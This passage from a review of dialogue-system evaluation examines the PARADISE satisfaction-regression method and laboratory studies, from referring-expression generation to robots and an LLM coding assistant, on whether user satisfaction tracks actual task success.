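Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), assume that a dialogue system should maximise user satisfaction, and that satisfaction depends on success at the task and on the costs of the conversation, such as its length. Their method estimates from data how much each factor affects satisfaction. They illustrate it with invented data, loosely based on Danieli and Gerbino's results, for two timetable services. Agent A asks callers to confirm each item explicitly, and Agent B confirms implicitly.

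The evaluator first lists the task's attributes and their possible values in a table. A simplified timetable task, with rush-hour trains between four cities, needs four attributes. The right-hand column gives the correct values for one test scenario.

| Attribute | Possible values | Who has to learn it | Key for the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System | Torino |
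| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System | Milano |
| Part of the day | Morning, evening | System | Evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | Caller | 8 pm |

The table lists the information that the two parties must exchange, but not how they exchange it. An evaluator can therefore use the same key for both agents, no matter how different their conversations are.

The next step measures task success. The evaluator fills in the same table from each conversation, compares it with the key, and calculates kappa, the statistic that the previous section used for agreement between raters. Here the two "raters" are the conversations and the key, so the observed agreement is the proportion of entries that match. Walker and colleagues estimate the agreement expected by chance from the key alone. They take each value's share of all the entries, square it, and add up the squares.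 With 100 conversations and four attributes there are 400 entries. Milano is the departure city in 30 of them, so it contributes (30/400)², and all fourteen values together give 0.079. Agent A's conversations match the key in 318 entries and Agent B's in 236:

- Agent A: κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777
- Agent B: κ = (0.590 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

Kappa corrects for chance so that evaluators can compare tasks of different difficulty, since guessing right between two options is easier than among fifty. But pooling all the attributes underestimates chance agreement, because a system rarely mistakes a city for a time of day. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest averaging a separate kappa for each attribute. On their figures, that gives about 0.70 for Agent A and 0.41 for Agent B, so the ranking stays the same and the gap widens.

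The third step counts the costs of the dialogue, which Walker and colleagues measure by the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances, those that correct a misunderstanding. An example call with Agent A takes 23 utterances, ten of them repairs. The same request to Agent B takes ten utterances, one of which counts as half a repair because the caller uses it both to correct the city and to give the time of travel.

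Kappa, seconds and utterances have different scales, so the fourth step converts each into a distance from its average, measured in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

Calls in the example average 38.6 utterances, with a standard deviation of 18.9. A call of 23 utterances therefore has a normalised length of (23 − 38.6) / 18.9 = −0.83.

The last step combines everything in one formula:

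Performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Each c is a cost, and α and the w's are weights. Multiple linear regression finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the formula's output and the satisfaction that users reported. An evaluator can then predict satisfaction from the logs without handing out more questionnaires.

"Performance" in this formula therefore means predicted satisfaction, a measure of user experience. Task performance is only one of the predictors, and its weight depends on the users' ratings.

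### The invented example

For the regression, Walker and colleagues use only 16 of their imaginary users, eight for each agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa over all 100 conversations | 0.777 | 0.555 |
| Average kappa of the eight users | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average number of utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Average number of repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Average satisfaction (ratings run from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
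| Average performance by the fitted formula | −0.44 | 0.44 |

A first regression on kappa, utterances and repairs finds that only kappa and repairs matter significantly. The number of utterances adds little because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs (their correlation is 0.91). A second regression with the two remaining predictors gives

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

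and explains 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Agent A's average kappa lies 0.24 standard deviations above the overall mean and its average number of repairs 0.69 above, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Agent B's is the mirror image.

So the agent with the higher task success gets the lower score. The difference is not significant by the usual standard (p < 0.07), and Walker and colleagues call it only a trend. The difference arises because the imaginary callers disliked repairs. Six of Agent A's eight callers exchanged every item correctly, yet their average satisfaction was 2.3, while the four who did so with Agent B averaged 5.5. For Agent A to score higher on these data, success would need about 2.8 times the weight of repairs, but the regression gave it about half their weight.

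Because the formula is fitted to satisfaction, it is also limited by what callers know. In Hastie and colleagues' experiment, many of the callers asking about restaurants thought they had succeeded when they had not. Walker and colleagues point out that kappa, the measure of success, gives the same credit for a slow local train as for an express.

Walker and colleagues also apply the formula to parts of a conversation. For the parts where the agents correct a misheard departure city, it gives Agent A's strategy a score of −0.28 and Agent B's a score of 0.45. A developer could use such scores to choose a strategy for one step without changing the rest of the system. This works only if people like part of a call for the same reasons they like a whole call, an assumption they say needs testing.

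### Fits on real systems

Real callers are less predictable than invented ones. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (1997) applied PARADISE to a system that read people their email over the telephone. One version led the conversation with specific questions, and the other let the user take the lead as well. The fitted formula was

Performance = 0.63 × N(recognition score) − 0.32 × N(user turns)

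and it explained 42% of the variance in satisfaction. By this formula the version that led the conversation did better (0.21 against −0.21). Task success had no significant effect once the formula included how well the system recognised speech and how often the user had to speak.

In Litman and Pan's test of TOOT, task success did help predict user satisfaction. Together with speech recognition and elapsed time, it explained 55% of the variance. The experiment compared a version with fixed dialogue strategies with one that let callers say "change strategy", for example to make the system ask for one item at a time. Callers who could change the strategy found the right train in 80% of calls, against 55% for the others. They were also more satisfied, with an average score of 31.6 against 26.7.

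The measures did not always move together. Among callers whose system began by leading the conversation and confirming everything, those who could change the strategy had worse speech recognition (83% against 88%) but were no less willing to use the service again (3.6 against 3.5). Litman and Pan suggest that people accept a slightly worse system in return for a sense of control. With only five callers in each group, this explanation is a guess about a small difference.

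Both formulas leave roughly half of the variation in satisfaction unexplained. Some of it probably comes from taste or mood, which logs don't record. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a study of people's use of a robot that served coffee, found that interaction data alone could not model satisfaction effectively, and then added facts about the users to the regression.

A formula that fits one system may also fail on another. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula to a new system or task before researchers had repeated the analysis on many systems and tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reviews later tests in which researchers fitted the regression on one system and used it to predict satisfaction with another. The results varied widely. A formula fitted on ELVIS, the email reader, predicted satisfaction with TOOT much better than satisfaction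 with ANNIE, a voice dialling service. Developers can't tell how well a formula will predict satisfaction with a new system without new questionnaires, so reusing one saves less than it appears to.

### What the weights mean

*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) examines the method in detail, using two experiments with a telephone weather service. Earlier studies had found speech recognition to be such a strong predictor of user satisfaction that it could hide the effects of other factors, so a hidden person took the place of the speech recognizer in both experiments. In the first, with 76 users, that person also decided what the system should do next, while in the second, with 68 users, a newly built dialogue manager did. The users filled in the eight-question form.

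| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for satisfaction | −0.69 × N(replies that no data were available) − 0.16 × N(replies steering the user to available data) | −0.30 × N(share of checking moves) + 0.18 × N(κ) − 0.23 × N(average time) |
| Variance explained | 58% | 26% |
| Variance explained before removing outliers | 44% | 18% |

The two formulas have no predictor in common, although the service, the questionnaire and the kind of task were the same. Hajdinjak and Mihelič then repeated the analysis with the sum of four questions that they thought reflected the dialogue manager's work, and again the formulas had no predictor in common. They think the difference between the systems explains much of this. The weather data were sparse, and the new dialogue manager consistently steered users towards what was available, so replies that no data existed no longer lowered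 satisfaction.

On that reading, the weights describe what bothered people about one version of one system. Its developer can use them to decide what to fix, but they are out of date once the fault is gone, and they don't show what users value in general.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič also advise removing one of any two predictors whose correlation is above 0.7, because small changes in the data can move weight between strongly correlated predictors. Such pairs are not always obvious; in the first experiment, the number of missing replies was correlated with the number of help messages. The researchers also recommend normalising the satisfaction scores before the regression and converting the predictions back afterwards. If satisfaction averages 30 with a standard deviation of 5, a prediction of 31 for a user who reported 32 is off by 3%. After normalisation, the same two numbers are 0.2 and 0.4,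 an error of 50%. The error in questionnaire points is the same, so converting back makes a prediction easier to interpret but no more accurate.

The satisfaction score itself is a deeper problem. In 2000, Kate Hone and Robert Graham objected that the questions rested on neither theory nor careful empirical work, and that adding up the answers makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Hajdinjak and Mihelič therefore fitted a separate model to each question. In the first experiment, the number of "no data" replies was the strongest predictor for all five questions they could compare across experiments, even the one about whether the system was easy to understand, which is meant to be a question about the voice. This was probably because people who had failed to get a forecast marked everything down. If so, the eight questions did not measure eight separate things. In the second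 experiment, the strongest predictors differed from question to question.

They propose instead adding up only the questions that bear on the part of the system under study. In the second experiment, this raised the explained variance from 26% to 46%. But they chose the four questions partly because regression could model them well, which would have raised the figure anyway.

### Programmers and a coding assistant

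Speech recognition, which dominated the early formulas, plays no part in a typed conversation with a chatbot. The most common failure there is a fluent but wrong answer, which users may not notice. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) used PARADISE to study such a case in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, presented at the SIGDIAL conference in August 2026.

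NFR stands for non-functional requirement, a property that a whole program should have, such as security, rather than a single function it should perform. The researchers drew 148 of these from HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. One is that the system must have procedures for creating passwords. They hired 49 programmers to check the requirements against iTrust, a test-bed health records program, with the help of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. For each requirement, Copilot had to rate how well the program met it on a four-step scale from "satisfied" to "denied", explain its reasoning and point to the relevant code. The programmers then rated their agreement with each part from 1 to 4. Two experts had worked out the correct answers beforehand, first independently and then by resolving their differences.

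| Part of the answer | Programmers' average rating (out of 4) | Match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.27 | F1 of 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | BERTScore of 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | F1 of 0.203 |

F1 combines precision (the share of the assistant's answers that were right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it gave), and a perfect score is 1. The programmers liked the code locations best, although the assistant did worst on them. For the password requirement, it pointed to the code that resets passwords instead of the code that creates them, and the participant still strongly agreed.

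The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Verdicts were on a four-step scale, so an assistant got no credit for answering "weakly satisfied" where the experts had "satisfied", though a programmer might reasonably agree with either. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, so a score of 0.520 does not mean that half of the reasoning was wrong. The F1 for code location also doesn't match the reported precision (0.151) and recall (0.142), which would give about 0.146. Still, all of these figures are low, and none of these objections explains why people agreed so readily with file names that were mostly wrong.

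The researchers then asked what did predict satisfaction. After removing 15 participants' low-quality responses they had 34 conversations, of which the regression used 32. They began with 21 predictors and removed the least significant one at a time until every remaining predictor was significant:

N(satisfaction) = −0.583 × N(average words per reply) − 0.485 × N(information-giving turns) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns)

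People were less satisfied when replies were long and when many turns provided information, and more satisfied when the assistant took the initiative. Task success was the last predictor removed from the formula (p = 0.134). The researchers conclude that the system's correctness did not predict satisfaction, and they warn developers against training a system to maximise this formula because its wrong answers would become more convincing.

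The warning is sensible, but the regression is weak evidence for the conclusion. Thirty-two conversations are very few for 21 predictors. With that many predictors, even random numbers would explain about 68% of the variance, and the full model explained 73%. The final formula explains at most 42%. Its weights also depend on a handful of cases, since 12 of the assistant's 36 proactive turns occurred in one conversation. The number of information-giving turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so the formula cannot show whether users disliked too much information or long conversations.

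A predictor that is not significant in so small a sample may still matter. The p-value of 0.134 corresponds to a partial correlation (the correlation left after allowing for the three other predictors) of about 0.28 in size, and in a sample of 32 only values above about 0.37 are significant. If the true partial correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three. The data are compatible with task success having no effect on satisfaction, and also with it having a fairly strong effect.

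It is also unclear what "task success" measured. The researchers describe it as the kappa of the original method, but its values run from 0.55 to 1.80, and a kappa can't be greater than 1. The slides of their talk give no other formula. It averaged 0.95 even though the assistant's verdicts agreed poorly with the experts', so it may have measured something other than correctness. The direct comparison of ratings with expert answers is better evidence that programmers failed to notice errors.

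### When users reward success

Two studies from 2025 help to explain when satisfaction follows success. *Substance over Style* (2025) tested chatbots that coach people towards goals such as lowering stress. Users were more satisfied with a chatbot that had a realistic and engaging personality and handled their feedback well. Whether they said it had helped them set SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) was not significantly related to their satisfaction. Users were less satisfied when a chatbot asked about the motives behind a goal, although some praised the chatbot that did this, and one called its "why" questions more in-depth than those of the other chatbots. Coaches are supposed to ask uncomfortable questions, so lower satisfaction may not mean worse coaching. The study can't settle this, because the predictors and the outcome in its regression were both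 users' opinions.

*AURA* (2025) found that task success affected which conversations people preferred. Participants compared conversations in which AI agents handled airline or shop requests. In the airline test, two agents completed the same share of tasks (26%), and participants preferred the one with the higher score on PIPA, a measure that covers more than the final outcome. In the shop test, two agents had the same PIPA score but completed 15% and 36% of their tasks, and participants preferred the more successful one.

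A plausible reason for the difference is that failure was easier to see in the shop. A customer who asked for a refund and didn't get one can tell from the conversation, whereas a programmer who receives the wrong file name has to open the file and understand it to notice the mistake. Satisfaction can reflect task success only as far as users can check it before they fill in the form.

### Predicting satisfaction turn by turn

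A questionnaire at the end of a conversation records the user's judgement of the conversation as a whole. Developers would also like to know which reply spoiled it, and to estimate the satisfaction of the many users who never fill in a form. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict satisfaction for each turn or for the whole conversation. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* describes a 2009 model in which satisfaction develops over time, with each judgement depending on what has just happened and on the judgements before it.

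The labels for such training usually come from annotators, because users supply so few. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), there were only 3.5% as many user ratings of whole conversations as annotator ratings of turns. By this report's definitions, a program trained on annotators' labels predicts an intrinsic judgement, even if it is called a satisfaction model.

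Averaging turn ratings can give a misleading picture of a whole conversation. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) gives the example of a user who asks for a cab to work. The system asks for the time and then asks the user to confirm the booking at a price of $50, and both turns get 5 out of 5. The user then cancels the ride, yet the average turn rating is 3.7, which suggests success. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) describes "fatal turns", single exchanges that ruin a conversation whatever happens in the rest of it. Methods that combine the scores of individual turns give them too little weight. The study's annotation form has separate questions about progress towards the user's goals, how many goals the user completed, and how much friction there was.

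Most turns in these collections are satisfactory, so a program can look accurate while missing the failures. *CAUSE* (2024) tested this by using language models to rewrite conversations with satisfied users into ones with dissatisfied users, then adding them to two standard test sets. As the share of dissatisfied conversations grew, the best specially trained programs performed much worse, while open-source language models given only a few examples in their prompts declined less. A developer whose new version is much worse than the old one would face the same shift, and would especially need a reliable warning.

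People also differ in what satisfies them and in how generously they rate. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations about planning recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill, in which 90 Chinese users rated 6,474 of the replies they received. Because the ratings come from the users instead of annotators, the benchmark directly tests whether a program can predict what a particular user felt.

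| How the program predicted the rating | Correlation with the user's own rating |
|---|---|
| Smaller language models (BERT) trained on labelled turns | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| General model judges with various prompts | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Reuse of the same user's ratings from earlier conversations | 0.33 |
| Model judge with a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences | 0.36 |

The best program's predictions account for about 13% of the variance in the users' ratings (the square of the 0.36 correlation). Reusing a person's old ratings did almost as well, which suggests that much of what can be predicted is the person's own taste and scoring habits. The general judges, which had no information about the user, did much worse, although such model judges agree fairly well with readers' preferences between two answers. Wang and colleagues recommend their program for screening new models cheaply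 before a study with real users, and say it does not replace one.

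## Laboratory tasks with earlier systems

Researchers can test whether a system helps people by giving participants a task with a known answer and recording how well they do it. Before large language models, several groups did this and also collected scores for the systems' text or opinions from their users. These experiments directly test whether the system that people like more, or whose text scores better, also helps them more. The success rates themselves are of little interest now because the systems were far weaker than today's.

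### Picking out an object from its description

Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, compared 15 systems on one small part of a conversation, describing one of several visible objects so that the reader can pick it out. If the screen shows a red chair, a blue chair and a red desk, "the chair" is ambiguous, but "the red chair" is enough to identify the object.

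The systems came from a 2007 competition that used pictures of furniture and people. Each system received the attributes of every object on the screen and selected the ones to mention. A simple program then put the selected attributes into words, so the experiment tested the choice of attributes and not the phrasing.

Most of the intrinsic scores measured how closely a description resembled one that a person had produced for the same object. Six of them, including BLEU, compared the words, and two compared the attributes. The simpler of those two is the Dice coefficient:

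Dice = 2 × (attributes in both descriptions) / (attributes in the system's description + attributes in the person's)

If a person mentions an object's type and colour, and the system mentions its type, colour and size, the Dice score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Belz and Gatt also calculated minimality, the share of descriptions that pick out the object with as few attributes as possible.

To measure task performance, Belz and Gatt had people read the descriptions and click on the matching picture. In one experiment the description and the pictures appeared together. In the other, participants read the description first and then called up the pictures, so the computer could time reading and searching separately. Belz and Gatt report 30 participants and 2,250 trials. The trial count seems to be per experiment, since the error rates fit 150 trials per system.

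People took significantly longer with some systems than with others, but no intrinsic score correlated significantly with task performance in the expected direction. Five of the systems, identified by their competition codes, illustrate why. Their times and errors come from the experiment that separated reading from searching.

| System | BLEU | Dice | Minimality | Reading time | Search time | Errors |
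|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBN | 0.521 | 0.770 | 1% | 1,838 ms | 2,189 ms | 6.0% |
| DIT-DS | 0.457 | 0.750 | 0% | 1,304 ms | 1,859 ms | 2.0% |
| T-AS | 0.342 | 0.645 | 0% | 1,229 ms | 1,766 ms | 4.7% |
| T-RS+ | 0.303 | 0.669 | 0% | 1,278 ms | 1,815 ms | 1.3% |
| IS-FBS | 0.166 | 0.368 | 100% | 1,461 ms | 2,182 ms | 7.3% |

IS-FBN came closest to the human descriptions on seven of the eight similarity scores, yet people read its descriptions more slowly than any other system's. IS-FBS resembled the human descriptions least, and people took almost as long to find the object with it as with IS-FBN. DIT-DS had the second-highest BLEU score, and its readers were quick and made few mistakes. BLEU scores alone would not have predicted which of these systems people would find easy to use.

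IS-FBS always gave the shortest description that identified the object. This may have slowed the searches, because details that aren't needed to identify an object can still help someone find it. If there is only one chair on the screen, "the chair" identifies it, but "the red chair" lets the reader ignore everything that isn't red.

Two intrinsic scores did correlate significantly with task performance, but in the wrong direction. Higher scores on NIST, the variant of BLEU that favours informative words, correlated with longer reading times (0.54), and higher minimality correlated with longer search times (0.56). Each correlation depends on one system. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.02 for NIST without IS-FBN, and about 0.20 for minimality without IS-FBS. This suggests that the scores were unrelated to performance, not that better scores make a description worse.

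Some systems' descriptions did take longer to use, and the scores missed this. Across systems, the total time in one experiment correlated at 0.83 with the reading time in the other, so the differences were not just noise. The error counts are less informative. They ranged from 2 to 11 in 150 trials, the differences between systems were not significant, and no score can predict differences that are mostly chance. With only 15 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate relationship.

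Belz and Gatt concluded that researchers should not treat resemblance to human text as a sign of quality until they have checked whether text that resembles it more is also more useful to people. The human descriptions in their data contained the details people happened to mention, and nobody had shown that those were the most helpful ones.

### Errors that users can ignore

Belz and Gatt's participants read isolated phrases, but Schneider, van der Sluis and Luz (2010) tested machine translation inside a conversation in *Comparing Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of MT Output in a Dialogue System*. They wrote English replies for a service that helps people find an internet connection in Ireland and translated them into German with Google's and Systran's online translators.

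Three German speakers compared the two translations of 28 replies without any surrounding conversation. They preferred Google's in 20, 18 and 18 cases, and agreed well (kappas of 0.67 to 0.84). Each system's translations added or left out a total of 226 words compared with a human translation, so the two intrinsic measures already disagreed. The judges probably preferred Google's translations because of Systran's wrong words. Two of the judges later counted about twice as many wrong words in Systran's translations as in Google's, while the third counted 21 in each.

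Eight German exchange students then talked to both versions, looking for a cheap connection with one and a fast connection with the other. They spoke aloud and read the replies on a screen. A hidden person listened and picked the replies, so the versions differed only in their translations.

The judges preferred Google's translations, but the students' results did not clearly favor them. Conversations with Google's translations were about half a minute shorter on average, but the students took more turns (113 in total, against 85 with the other version). When asked whether they had serious problems understanding the German, the students' answers averaged 4.13 for both versions, on a scale where 5 meant strong disagreement.

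Interviews afterwards helped explain this. Systran had translated "kilobyte upload speed" as "Kilobyteantriebskraftgeschwindigkeit", a nonexistent word that turns "upload" into something like propulsive force. Many of the students noticed how absurd it was only when the interviewer showed it to them. One had taken it for another computer term, and another had seen "Kilobyte" and skipped the rest. They were scanning for the number next to it, which was correct.

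Eight people are too few to show that the translations were equally useful. The questionnaire was also noisy. The same hidden person understood the students' speech in both versions, but the students rated the Systran version as better at understanding them (2.25 against 3.00, where 1 meant strong agreement). Schneider and colleagues suspect an order effect, because students usually preferred whichever version they used second. A real difference between the translations would have had to be larger than this gap in ratings to stand out. Schneider and colleagues also measured what they call task success with questionnaire items, so in this report's terms it is user experience. The students said that the offers were easy to find, but the published results don't show whether they found the best ones.

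Speech recognition has a standard intrinsic score, the word error rate:

Word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / (words actually spoken)

In 16 conversations, pairs of people worked on a map task by talking through speech recognition software. In a map task, one person typically describes a route and the other has to reproduce it. The software's error rate did not correlate with measures such as the time they took, even when errors were counted by character, syllable or phoneme (a single speech sound).

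The formula weights every word equally, so losing "the" counts as much as losing "left", though only losing "left" sends the partner the wrong way. A partner who misses an important word can also ask for it again. However, 16 conversations are enough to detect only a fairly strong correlation.

### Liking a text and learning from it

Hastie and colleagues, whose restaurant experiment is described in the first section, reviewed earlier tests of text generation in interactive systems and found mixed results. Two related projects about museum exhibits had opposite results.

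For a museum's jewellery gallery, ILEX, the Intelligent Labelling Explorer, wrote labels that could refer back to pieces the visitor had already seen. Its evaluators compared it with a version with fixed pages. According to Hastie and colleagues, users' opinions of the two differed significantly, but the extrinsic measures did not. M-PIRO, a later system based on ILEX, described exhibits in a virtual museum. Its better version improved people's recall but had little effect on how much they enjoyed the texts.

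In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of a Natural Language Generation System*, Karasimos and Isard (2004) ran the M-PIRO experiment with 20 Greek and 20 English speakers. Each participant read about six ancient coins and six ancient vessels. One set was in plain text, with one fact per sentence. The other was in structured text, which combined related facts and compared each exhibit with earlier ones. After each set, the participant took a multiple-choice test scored out of 17.

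| | Structured text | Plain text | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score (out of 17) | 12.8 | 10.5 | |
| Readers who found it more fluent | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Readers who found it more interesting | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Readers who found it more enjoyable | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Readers' estimate of how much they learned (out of 5) | 3.65 | 3.12 | |

The difference in test scores was large and highly significant, and only one English or Greek reader did better with the plain text. According to the paper's summary, readers also found the structured texts more interesting, but the gap was 14 people against 10, and most of the differences in opinion were not significant.

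The test may have favored the structured text. When that text introduced a jar from the classical period, it repeated that the earlier vessels were archaic, and some test questions were about what the exhibits had in common. That advantage is fair if a museum wants visitors to remember such things, but the gain might have been smaller on a test of details that the comparisons never mention.

Readers' estimates of their own learning did match the test results, even though they had not seen their scores. They had just taken both tests, so they probably knew which answers had come more easily. Their enjoyment did not indicate this. Whether user experience agrees with task performance can therefore depend on what the evaluator asks and what the user has had a chance to find out.

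In a third project, CLASSiC, the two kinds of measure improved together. Hastie and Belz report that the researchers compared two complete systems that differed only in the component that generates text. Callers had significantly more task success with the version that had learned how to present information than with the version that used hand-written rules, and they also rated its voice quality higher. If only the text generator differed, both systems had the same voice, and callers who got what they wanted may have rated everything more favorably.

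### Callers who didn't know they had failed

The restaurant experiment compared training examples labelled by hand with examples labelled automatically. Its users had no test to take, and they rarely recognised a failure, according to call counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Labelled by hand | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 365 | 299 |
| Calls that the caller reported as successful | 346 (94.79%) | 268 (89.63%) |
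| Calls that the annotator judged successful | 222 (60.82%) | 183 (61.20%) |
| Failed calls | 143 | 116 |
| Failed calls that callers reported as successful, at least | 124 (87%) | 85 (73%) |

The last row is a minimum, because some callers may have reported failure after a call that the annotator counted as a success.

Callers seem to have counted any restaurant as a success, but the annotator checked everything they had asked for. In one scenario, callers had to find an Indian restaurant in the city centre, or an African one if there was none, and ask for its address and whether it was good for lunch.

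The callers had little reason to be careful. They were crowd workers who received $2 for completing four calls, whether or not the calls succeeded. They were not going to eat at the restaurant, so a wrong recommendation would not affect them. The questionnaire also measured success with a single yes-or-no question and included no reminder of what the scenario required.

The two versions had equal actual success, so something else must explain the five-point difference in reported success. About 4% of the sentences from the automatically trained version were odd, such as a claim that a restaurant was "a perfect place for children out". Its turns were also slightly shorter, which Hastie and colleagues think may be due to missing or confused information. Callers who heard the odd sentences may have trusted the system less, even when its answer was right. The difference in reported success is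 significant at the usual level, but the test treated every call as independent even though the 72 participants made about nine calls each, so the result is less certain than it looks.

The choice of measure affects what a developer should do next. Hastie and colleagues tested whether automatic labelling, which saves a lot of work, could match labelling by hand. It did on task performance, but it still needed improvement according to the callers' own reports. Both results are useful, since people who distrust a system may stop calling it, but only task performance measures whether callers got what they asked for.

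### A robot that gives building instructions

In the restaurant study, the same change to a system affected opinions but not outcomes. A group in Munich and Edinburgh found this pattern twice with a robot that had two arms and a talking head, and also found a change that affected outcomes but not opinions.

*Evaluating Description and Reference Strategies in a Cooperative Human-Robot Dialogue System*, by Foster, Giuliani and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 43 people built three wooden toys while a robot handed them pieces and told them in German what to do. The researchers varied whether the robot named a part before explaining how to build it ("To make a snowman, ...") or gave the steps first and the name afterwards. They also varied whether the robot said "the red cube" or "this red cube" as it held out a piece.

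People who heard the name first asked the robot to repeat itself 1.14 times on average, against 2.62 times for the others, but their opinions of the robot were no different. People who heard "this red cube" rated the instructions as easier to understand (4.10 out of 5 against 3.44), but did no better on any objective measure.

Foster and colleagues suggest that people notice at once when they don't understand an instruction, ask for it again, and don't hold it against the robot later. A slightly unnatural "the" doesn't stop people from finding the cube, but it affects their general impression. The study had many outcome measures and no specific predictions, so a chance finding was possible.

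In the follow-up experiment, reported in *Situated Reference in a Hybrid Human-Robot Interaction System*, Giuliani, Foster and colleagues did predict that people would prefer talking with a robot that adapted its wording to the situation, but they made no prediction about performance. They gave 41 people a building plan with a deliberate mistake, such as a yellow cube where the toy needed a red one, and the robot corrected people who followed the mistake. One version of the robot described objects the same way every time, while the adaptive version also used "it" and "this cube" where a person might.

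| Average result | Constant wording | Adaptive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 404 s | 410 s |
| Requests to repeat an instruction | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Toys built correctly (out of 2) | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| Rating of the robot's conversation (out of 100) | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| Overall rating (out of 100) | 72.1 | 71.8 |

Only the rating of the conversation differed significantly (p = 0.036). The overall ratings were almost the same, partly because people rated the robot with constant wording as slightly more intelligent, though that difference could be due to chance. An evaluator who had asked only for an overall rating would have missed the effect.

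Foster, Giuliani and Isard (2014), in *Task-based evaluation of context-sensitive referring expressions in human-robot dialogue*, combined the two experiments and likewise concluded that the wording improved ratings but did not change performance. Performance was probably equal because people make up for a partner's faults. Giuliani and colleagues mention research in which pairs of people doing similar building tasks kept up the quality of the result in all conditions but changed how they worked. If participants do the same with a robot, correctly built toys are a poor measure of how much trouble it caused them.

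The researchers also used PARADISE's regression method to find which objective measures were associated with satisfaction. In the follow-up, people who built more toys correctly and asked for fewer repetitions were more satisfied, and these two measures explained 40% of the variance in the overall rating. Satisfaction and performance were therefore related across people, even though the change in wording improved ratings of the conversation without affecting performance. Both findings can hold because people who struggle tend to be less successful and less satisfied, whichever version they use. A change that makes users more satisfied does not necessarily make them more successful.

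Foster, Giuliani and Knoll report in *Comparing Objective and Subjective Measures of Usability in a Human-Robot Dialogue System* that the same method explained only about 6% of the variance in overall satisfaction in the earlier experiment. In that experiment, people who had longer conversations were more satisfied, whereas studies of telephone services had mostly found the opposite. The researchers suggest that speed matters less when the aim is to build something together, or that talking to a robot was a novelty.

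Participants were also poor judges of their own skill. On average they rated their success at 4.1 out of 5, but only 55% of them had built the first toy correctly. When the robot asked whether they remembered how to build a part they had made before, those who said yes were no more likely to get it right than those who said no.

### Control and realism

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers controlled what changed. In the robot experiment, all participants received the same pieces in the same positions, and the researchers assigned each person a version. When the groups rated the instructions differently, the word "this" was a credible cause. Records of ordinary use rarely support such a conclusion, because people who choose one version of a service may differ from those who choose another.

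The same control can make a task unrealistically simple. In the first edition of GIVE, a treasure hunt in a virtual world, players could move only in equal steps and face only four directions. One of the best systems therefore gave instructions like "Move three steps forward", which would be useless to someone walking through a real building. A ranking from this edition would have mostly reflected how well systems suited the grid. The organisers let players move freely in the second edition.

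Systems may also perform equally well only because the task is so easy that most people succeed with any of them. In Belz and Gatt's experiment, every description fitted only the intended object, and some of Karasimos and Isard's readers had nearly perfect scores with both kinds of text.

The participants were unusual too. Those in the robot study were mostly young, and many studied mathematics or computer science. Both they and the restaurant callers were paid, which gives people a reason to finish a conversation that a member of the public might abandon. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) examines calls to one bus information service from both laboratory recruits and the public. Hastie and Belz, citing later work by Ai, report that measures of dialogue quality vary significantly with the kind of caller.

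## Laboratory tasks with chatbots built on language models

A chatbot built on a large language model can often do a user's whole task by itself, which few earlier systems could. Researchers can therefore test the model alone on a complete problem, then give the same problem to people who use the model for help. The model-alone score is intrinsic and the users' score is extrinsic, but both count correct answers to the same questions, so researchers can compare them directly.

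Mina Lee and colleagues set out an early framework for studying people and models together in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022). Its five tasks are social dialogue, question answering, crossword puzzles, inventing metaphors and summarising text. Evaluators record the steps of each exchange as well as its result. Later experiments have applied the same approach to medicine, exam questions and programming.

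### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five responses: treating the problem at home, seeing a general practitioner, getting urgent primary care, going to a hospital emergency department or calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

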